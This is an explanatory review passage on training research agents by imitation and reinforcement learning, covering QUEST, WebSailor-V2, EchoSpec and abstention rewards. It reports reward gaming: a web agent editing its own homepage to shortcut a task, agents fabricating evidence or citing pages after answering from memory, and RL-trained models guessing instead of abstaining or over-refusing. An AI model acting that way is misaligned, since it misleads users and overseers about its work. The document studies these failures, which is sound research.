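QUEST, from Ohio State University and Amazon, covers long reports as well as short factual answers. Its teacher was Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's open agent. For tasks with checkable answers, a separate program graded each run against a tree of small criteria, and the filter kept only runs with full marks. The teacher made five attempts at each task, then three more for every failed attempt, with that attempt's grading included in the prompt. Some of the kept runs were therefore produced with feedback on which criteria an earlier attempt had missed, which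 the student won't have.

Xie and colleagues compared four versions of the 35-billion-parameter model:

1. The base model, without further training.
2. The base model after SFT on the filtered runs. Most scores on factual tests rose, but scores on long reports fell below those of the base model.
3. The same, with an extra stage before SFT that taught the model to summarize its own research notes and extract facts from raw web pages. This improved scores overall.
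4. The third version after reinforcement learning. Scores on long reports rose substantially, while scores on GAIA and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, fell slightly.

The small losses may be noise, because these comparisons used 103 questions from GAIA and 130 from Humanity's Last Exam, where chance typically moves a score by about four points. The gain on reports is more interesting because imitation had made the model worse at writing them. The teacher was weak at this task, although GPT-5.2 had polished its reports. Reinforcement learning instead trained the student by comparing its report with a reference report by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the signal did not depend on the teacher's skill.

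QUEST's reward also checks evidence:

R = 0.75 × task score + 0.25 × task score × share of citations that the cited page supports

A right answer with no citations earns 0.75, and one with fully supported citations earns 1. If all four Hamar runs earned a full task score and only the sound search had a citation that its page supports, the rewards would be 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75. GRPO standardizes rewards within the group, so the sound search would get an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The evidence check makes up only a quarter of the reward, but it determines the whole update whenever the answers are equally good. A run that answers from memory and then finds a page to cite would still earn the full reward.

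Xie and colleagues also tried DPO on pairs of reports, but it did not help. Training was unstable and the model overfitted. They suspect that two long reports differ in too many ways for a small difference in score to mean much. DPO may have worked for OffSeeker because its pairs came mostly from searches with short answers, where it is easier to tell which of the two is better.

### Learning from failures

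A filter discards failed runs, while GRPO and DPO train the student to make them less likely. If learning from failures were the main benefit of the second stage, a method that trains only on the student's own successes should gain much less.

Vattikonda and colleagues provide some evidence on this in their study of web agents. They trained two students, each with a larger teacher of the same family. In the second stage, they used GRPO for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, they used rejection-sampling fine-tuning on its own successful runs because they found this more stable. The table gives success rates on new instances of tasks from training, for short web-page tasks (MiniWoB++) and office tasks (WorkArena).

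| Student and test | Untrained | Own runs only | Teacher's runs only | Teacher's runs, then own | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MiniWoB++ | 29.5 | 43.5 | 55.2 | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen, MiniWoB++ | 32.8 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama, WorkArena | 8.3 | 8.0 | 28.4 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| Qwen, WorkArena | 5.2 | 4.5 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 33.3 |

The second stage added 12.0 points to the Llama student and 8.0 to the Qwen student on MiniWoB++. On WorkArena, it added 7.0 and 7.5 points. The student that never trained on its failures gained nearly as much on average as the one that did. The students also differ in other ways, but the result agrees with the evidence from mathematics that penalizing wrong runs adds a small benefit to training on fresh successes.

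Li and colleagues found that using all of WebSailor-V2's failed runs made training unstable, and that the model could lose the required output format after long training. They therefore ignored runs that hit the length limit without an answer, since those runs might have been going well when they were cut off. They still penalized malformed output and invalid tool calls, because those are clear faults.

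Partial credit makes failed runs more useful. QUEST needed it because its 864 factual tasks for reinforcement learning were ones the teacher had never solved. If the reward had been simply right or wrong, most groups would have contained only failures, and GRPO would have learned nothing from them. QUEST instead scores runs against a tree of criteria, so a run that meets three of five conditions scores higher than one that meets two. The *Mind DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, similarly gives credit for each intermediate name on the way to the answer. The name can appear in the model's own reasoning or in a search result, so recalling it earns the same credit as finding it.

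### Practice in the student's own situations

A student trained by imitation sees only the situations that its teacher reached. Once it makes a move the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training didn't cover. Suppose this happens with a probability of 2% at each tool call. The chance that it has not happened after 38 calls, the average length of OpenResearcher's correct runs, is 0.98³⁸, or 46%. After 72 calls it is 23%. This would explain why a second stage of training helps more on BrowseComp than on easier tests, though the 2% is invented and nobody has measured the real rate for research agents.

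Imitation can fail in an unfamiliar setting. QUEST's second version did worse on BrowseComp-Plus because that test provides only a search tool, and the student kept calling other tools that its teacher had used. In InfoAgent, the share of repeated queries fell during reinforcement learning as the student learned, from its own attempts, to try new wordings. A copy of the model that skipped the imitation stage improved less at this and made only 9.7 tool calls per BrowseComp question, compared with 33.5 for the copy that had first imitated a teacher.

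That copy's scores also show that the second stage does more than repair faulty imitation. The copy scored 33.3% on Xbench-DeepSearch, against 28.0% for the model trained only by imitation. On BrowseComp, which needs longer searches, the imitation-only model did better (4.7% against 3.0%).

Too much imitation can make reinforcement learning less effective. According to the *Mind DeepResearch Technical Report*, a model trained on more than 200,000 samples produced nearly identical runs across repeated attempts at a question. This left GRPO with little to learn from, since it compares runs with one another. A model trained on 20,000 to 40,000 samples explored well, but fewer than 30% of its runs were valid. Li Auto's team found the best balance at 100,000 to 150,000 samples.

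The team's rule for stopping imitation is stricter than their argument requires. They want at least two valid runs in a group of eight with 95% probability, and conclude that the error rate must be below 2.53%. An error rate of up to about 53% meets that condition. The 2.53% limit would apply if two particular runs both had to be valid. The team may have other reasons for wanting a low error rate, but by their own criterion they could stop imitation earlier and keep more variety.

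Switching early to reinforcement learning also saves compute. Vattikonda and colleagues reached the same score with 55% of the compute that pure imitation needed. That 55% includes the teacher's failed runs, which the filter discarded. Their tasks were short, so the saving may not carry over to searches of fifty steps.

None of this separates the effect of practicing on the student's own runs from the effect of the reward. *On-policy distillation* would help separate them, because the student produces the run and the teacher supplies the training signal for each token. The student therefore practices in its own situations without a reward for the final answer.

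### Reliability or new abilities

Some of the improvement may come from a student succeeding more often on questions it could already sometimes solve. To test this, Li and colleagues scored WebSailor-V2 both on a single attempt and on whether at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Test | Gain on one attempt | Gain on best of three |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| Chinese BrowseComp | 15.8 | 12.2 |
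| Xbench-DeepSearch | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GAIA | 8.1 | 2.9 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning expands what the model can solve on hard tests and mostly improves reliability on easier ones. The easier tests can't show much either way. If the model had a 61.7% chance on every Xbench question before reinforcement learning, it would already get at least one of three attempts right 94% of the time, leaving at most six points to gain. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the possible gain is larger, but still limited.

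BrowseComp scores have plenty of room to rise, and the figures suggest that reliability improved more than Li and colleagues allow. If the chance of success had risen from 24.4% to 35.3% on every question, the best-of-three score would have risen by 16 points, but it rose by only 7.5. The gains must have been concentrated on questions that the model already had a fair chance of solving, or came to solve almost every time. For example, a question that goes from 25% to 85% produces about the ratio they found between the best-of-three gain and the single-attempt gain.

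Neither score can show that an ability is new. If the earlier model could solve a question only once in fifty attempts, it would usually fail all three of its attempts, and a later success would look like a new ability. Giving the earlier model fifty or a hundred attempts at each question would be a better test.

InfoAgent's practice questions also suggest that reinforcement learning makes the student more reliable, because the student could already solve each of them in some of its attempts. Yet its BrowseComp score more than tripled, so practice on questions of medium difficulty can carry over to harder ones. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained WebSailor-V2 on the BrowseComp test questions themselves. It did substantially worse than after training on synthetic questions, which they attribute to the test set being small and irregular.

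In the web-agent study, reinforcement learning did little for tasks that the student couldn't solve at all. Of WorkArena's 33 tasks, 14 remained completely unsolved after both stages. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's limits and the lack of any reward to learn from.

### The teacher as a ceiling

A teacher's ability should limit a student that only imitates it, and reinforcement learning should help most once the student nears that limit. The web-agent results loosely fit this pattern. After imitation, the Llama student scored eight points below its teacher on both MiniWoB++ and WorkArena. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it scored four points above the teacher on MiniWoB++ and matched it on WorkArena. The four-point lead is within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that GRPO closed the gap.

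InfoAgent is an exception. Its teacher, OpenAI's o3, scored 50.9% on BrowseComp, while the student scored 4.7% after imitation and 15.3% after reinforcement learning. The student had failed to learn most of what the teacher could do, perhaps because it was small and saw only 32,000 tokens of each run, so the teacher's ability was not the limit. In FORT-Searcher, by contrast, the student nearly matched its teacher by imitation alone, and the published results don't show whether reinforcement learning would have improved it further.

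QUEST's smaller agent can be compared with its teacher, Tongyi DeepResearch, because both are built on Qwen3-30B. The student did worse than its teacher on BrowseComp (37.0% against 43.4%) and Humanity's Last Exam (24.6% against 32.9%). It did better on long reports (45.3 against 40.5) and on Mind2Web 2, which checks whether citations support an answer (28.6% against 16.7%). The student surpassed its teacher in the skills that QUEST's reward measures directly and that the teacher's own training had not focused on. The filter probably helped too, because the student imitated only teacher runs that earned full marks on factual tasks or, on reports, came close to the reference report or beat it.

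### The price of a narrow reward

Reinforcement learning improves what the reward measures, sometimes at the expense of other skills. Li Auto's team trained a 30-billion-parameter model to search, and it scored 47.1% on the Chinese BrowseComp. When they then used GRPO to train it to write better reports, report quality rose from 39.5 to 41.7, but the search score fell to 29.1%. Training with GSPO instead, a variant that limits each update by the probability of a whole response rather than each token, raised report quality to 44.1 and left the search score at 45.7%. So a large part of the loss came from the training method, not from a conflict between writing and searching.

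A reward can also teach the student something its designers didn't intend. In the web-agent study, one WorkArena task is to order hardware from a catalogue. An agent with administrator rights edited its own homepage to add a direct link to the order form instead of working through the catalogue. The environment marked the task as a success. The link remained in later sessions, where it caused other agents to fail.

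## EchoSpec: on-policy training that rewards guessing

Reinforcement learning usually rewards the same correct final answer that the outcome filter checks, so it can strengthen the habits that the filter lets through. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested one of these habits by removing the evidence for a question and recording whether the agent guessed or *abstained* (declined to answer).

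### Five ways to change the evidence

Their questions each need facts from two or more Wikipedia articles, and they know which passage states the answer. The agent searches 21 million passages, sees three per search and can search up to four times. Its prompt allows it to abstain. Yang and colleagues keep each question the same and change the collection, so they know the right response in advance. Applied to the Hamar question, their changes would look like this:

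| Version | Change to the collection | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence repeated | Adds reworded copies of the local history page | Hamar |
| False claim repeated | Adds up to eight pages that put the station in Lillehammer without giving evidence | Hamar |
| True claim repeated | Adds the same pages with "Hamar" in place of "Lillehammer" | Hamar |
| Evidence rewritten | Edits the history page itself to say Lillehammer | Lillehammer |
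| Evidence deleted | Hides the history page and related passages that give the answer | Abstain |

One of the real questions is when the employer of the architect William Flannery entered publishing. The employer was William Randolph Hearst, who started in 1887, but eight planted pages give the year as 1890. An agent trained with Search-R1 searched once, read the planted claim and answered 1890.

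Search-R1, a widely used method, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to search Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Its training collection contains no planted claims, so a model that stops at the first passage stating an answer usually earns the reward. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same kind of reward, eight false pages overturned 68% of its correct answers, up from 59%.

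Even accurate pages can mislead a fully trained agent. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added accurate pages about a slightly different question to the search results, and Tongyi DeepResearch gave the answer to that other question in 27% of its runs on Xbench-DeepSearch.

### Abstention collapses within 100 steps

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of the questions whose evidence was missing. After 100 steps of Search-R1 training, it abstained on 3% to 14% of them across three random seeds.

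Some of the abstention that training removed was unhelpful. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often with the evidence deleted than with it intact, so the untrained model often abstained on questions it could have answered. Training also made the model search more persistently, raising the number of searches per question from 1.2 to 2.5 in a test with a different search engine.

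On seven standard question-answering sets, the model's accuracy over all questions rose from 28.8% to 36.5%, but the share of its answers that were right fell from 41.1% to 37.2%. These figures imply that it went from answering about 70% of the questions to answering 98%, with only about a quarter of the extra answers right.

The size of the drop depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on only 5.0% of the deleted-evidence questions before training, so its abstention rate had little room to fall, and it was 2.8% afterward.

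### Why a guess costs nothing

If p is the chance that a guess is right, the expected reward for guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and the reward for abstaining is 0. Guessing therefore pays whenever p is above zero. Under GRPO, an abstention can never earn a positive advantage, because its reward is never above the group's average. If one run in a group of eight guesses correctly, GRPO pushes down the seven others equally, whether they guessed wrong or abstained.

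The outcome filter has the same flaw. Suppose a teacher searches carefully for the botanist's seed exchange, finds no page that names the town, and reports that the evidence is missing. The filter discards the run because the report doesn't match "Hamar". If the teacher had made the same searches and then guessed Hamar, the filter would have kept the run.

The filter also exaggerates how often the teacher guesses. In an invented example, a teacher's search fails in 400 runs. The teacher abstains in 300 of them and guesses in 100, and 10 of the guesses are right. The filter keeps those 10 runs and none of the abstentions. The teacher guessed in a quarter of its failed searches, but it guesses in every failed search that the student trains on.

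In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate 5,000 successful runs by GPT-OSS-120B. The prompt allowed the model to answer "not enough information", but it did so on 0.0% of the test questions and answered 47% wrongly. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, it abstained on 0.2%. A copy that skipped the imitation stage abstained on 0.5%. The paper reports no abstention rate for the untrained model, so the results don't show how much each method reduced abstention.

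Adding refusals to the imitation data helped. When 10% of the teacher's runs ended in a refusal, the student abstained on 10.9% of questions. The share of its answers that were right rose from 53.0% to 59.3%, while overall accuracy fell by only half a point. Raising the share of refusals to 30% didn't make the student abstain more.

Adding unanswerable questions to the reinforcement learning stage did much less for a student that had already imitated successful runs. Even when 30% of the training questions had no answer, the student abstained on only 1.8% of the test questions. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the student sometimes produces, and after imitation it almost never abstained.

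### Putting a price on wrong answers

EchoSpec is also the name of the training method that Yang and colleagues propose. It begins with filtered imitation, but its filter accepts a justified refusal. A 32-billion-parameter teacher attempts the altered questions with a hint that names the articles it needs. The filter keeps a run if it passes three checks:

- It retrieved the passage with the evidence and gave the right answer or, if the evidence was deleted, searched at least three times and abstained.
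- It searched for a hinted article only after the title had appeared in the question or in an earlier search result.
- It never mentioned the hint.

The second check matters because the student won't have the hint and must learn to find each name itself. Of the 3,582 runs that passed, 246 came from questions with deleted evidence.

The student then goes through 200 steps of reinforcement learning with this reward:

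- 1 for a right answer after retrieving the evidence, or for abstaining when the evidence is deleted
- 0.25 for a right answer without retrieving the evidence
- 0 for abstaining when the question has an answer
- −0.1 for anything else, including an answer to a question whose evidence is deleted

If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ and the student has retrieved the evidence, answering beats abstaining when p − λ(1 − p) is above zero, which means

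p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ at 0.1, the student should answer if it is more than 9% likely to be right. Without the evidence, a right answer gets a reward of only 0.25, so the threshold rises to 29%.

The table applies both rewards to the success rates from the earlier invented examples, for a question that has an answer. It leaves out a small bonus EchoSpec gives for reaching the relevant articles.

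| What the student does | Chance of being right | Expected reward, correctness only | Expected reward, EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the evidence, then answers | 60% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Answers from memory | 95% | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Guesses | 10% | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| Abstains | – | 0 | 0 |

EchoSpec gives a higher reward for searching than for answering from memory, and a higher reward for abstaining than for guessing. But, as with QUEST's reward, a model that recalls the answer and then retrieves a page confirming it still gets almost the full reward.

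Standard GRPO would defeat this design because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. In a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whatever the size of the penalty. When Yang and colleagues tried this with a penalty of 0.1, within 50 steps the student was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions. They therefore subtract the group's average from each reward but skip the division.

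The same arithmetic probably explains a failure that Zhang and colleagues report. They gave a reward of 0.05 for refusing, and a model that had skipped imitation learned to refuse 99.9% of the time. Their solution is to adjust the reward to the question. They first estimate the model's chance p of answering it correctly, then set the reward for refusing to

1 − p^γ

where γ controls how strongly the model should prefer to answer. With γ at 0.2, refusing earns 0.13 on a question that the model solves half the time and 0.45 on one that it solves 5% of the time. The reward also falls if the model starts refusing more often than expected. For a student that had first imitated a teacher, this raised the share of answers that were right from 55.9% to 66.2% and lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 52.9%.

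That behavior may not carry over to other settings. When Yang and colleagues tested the agent released by Zhang and colleagues on questions with deleted evidence, it never abstained. In 60% of those runs it was still requesting another search when it reached the four-search limit, and doubling the limit raised abstention to only about 0.5%.

### What EchoSpec changed

The first two columns come from the altered questions, and the last two from the seven standard question-answering sets. All the models started from Qwen2.5-7B.

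| Training | Abstains when evidence is deleted | Switches to a false claim on eight pages | Share of its answers that are right | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 58.8% | 41.1% | 28.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on correctness | 1.4% | 67.7% | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| EchoSpec's imitation stage only | 33.1% | 47.2% | 47.0% | about 37% |
| Both EchoSpec stages | 37.6% | 28.9% | 47.1% | 34.9% |

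The imitation stage alone did better than correctness-only reinforcement learning on the first three measures and about as well on accuracy. The second stage mainly made the student more resistant to repeated false claims.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the penalty for wrong answers, abstention on deleted evidence fell from 39.6% to 20.6% in a single training run with the same seed. Without the imitation stage, the student still abstained on 32.5% of these questions, but it switched to the repeated false claim 69.4% of the time. So the penalty preserves abstention, while imitation teaches the student to keep searching past a claim. Giving full credit for right answers without evidence made little difference to either measure.

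EchoSpec's abstention is still poorly targeted. The full method abstains on 37.6% of questions when the evidence is missing, but also on 27.8% when it is available. Some of those abstentions are reasonable because the student failed to find the evidence. On the standard question sets, the Search-R1 agent answered the questions that EchoSpec abstained on and got 78% of them wrong.

### Better answers with worse evidence

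An agent rewarded for correct answers can also learn to invent support for answers it already knows. In an example from *SOAR* (2026), Search-R1 failed to retrieve a key piece of evidence, made it up and still answered correctly. The reward would have reinforced the run.

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured this effect in an agent that answers medical questions by searching clinical guidelines and research abstracts. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter student on teacher runs that had passed both correctness and evidence checks. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward based only on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

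EchoSpec provides the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can undo the effect of a process filter. The incentive to guess may be stronger here than in web research, because most of the medical questions come with a short list of possible answers.

Chen and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if a separate model found that every claim was supported by its own citations. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%, so requiring evidence did not visibly reduce accuracy.

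Reinforcement learning on correctness doesn't make every part of an agent's research worse. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, analyzed 28,493 runs and found that agents trained this way were good at gathering evidence but weak at reasoning from it. Yang and colleagues' results agree on the first point. With one false page in the collection, their correctness-trained student retrieved the real evidence in 72% of runs, compared with 53% for the untrained model. (Both figures cover only questions that the model had answered correctly before the page was added.)

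### Imitation and reinforcement learning side by side

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several training methods on the same model. Their models receive retrieved documents with the question and don't search. One method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the model's own runs, with a filter that can accept "I don't know". They sampled 256 answers to each question and trained on a run that reached the right answer if there was one, and otherwise on a run that ended in "I don't know". The figures are averages over four question sets for Qwen2.5-7B.

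| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 40.9% | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| RFT that accepts "I don't know" | 41.1% | 30.2% | 28.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Whether the model abstains depends mostly on whether its training gives any credit for abstaining, and less on whether it learns by imitation or reinforcement. But that credit isn't always enough. The same fine-tuning barely changed how often Llama-3.1-8B abstained (8.2% before training, 8.8% after).

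For search agents, Zhang and colleagues come closest to directly comparing imitation of correct runs with correctness-only reinforcement learning, and both methods left abstention near zero. No study appears to make the same comparison for groundedness. Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used imitation data that had already passed an evidence check. All of these experiments use Wikipedia or medical questions that take a few searches, so the size of the effect on runs with dozens of searches is unknown.
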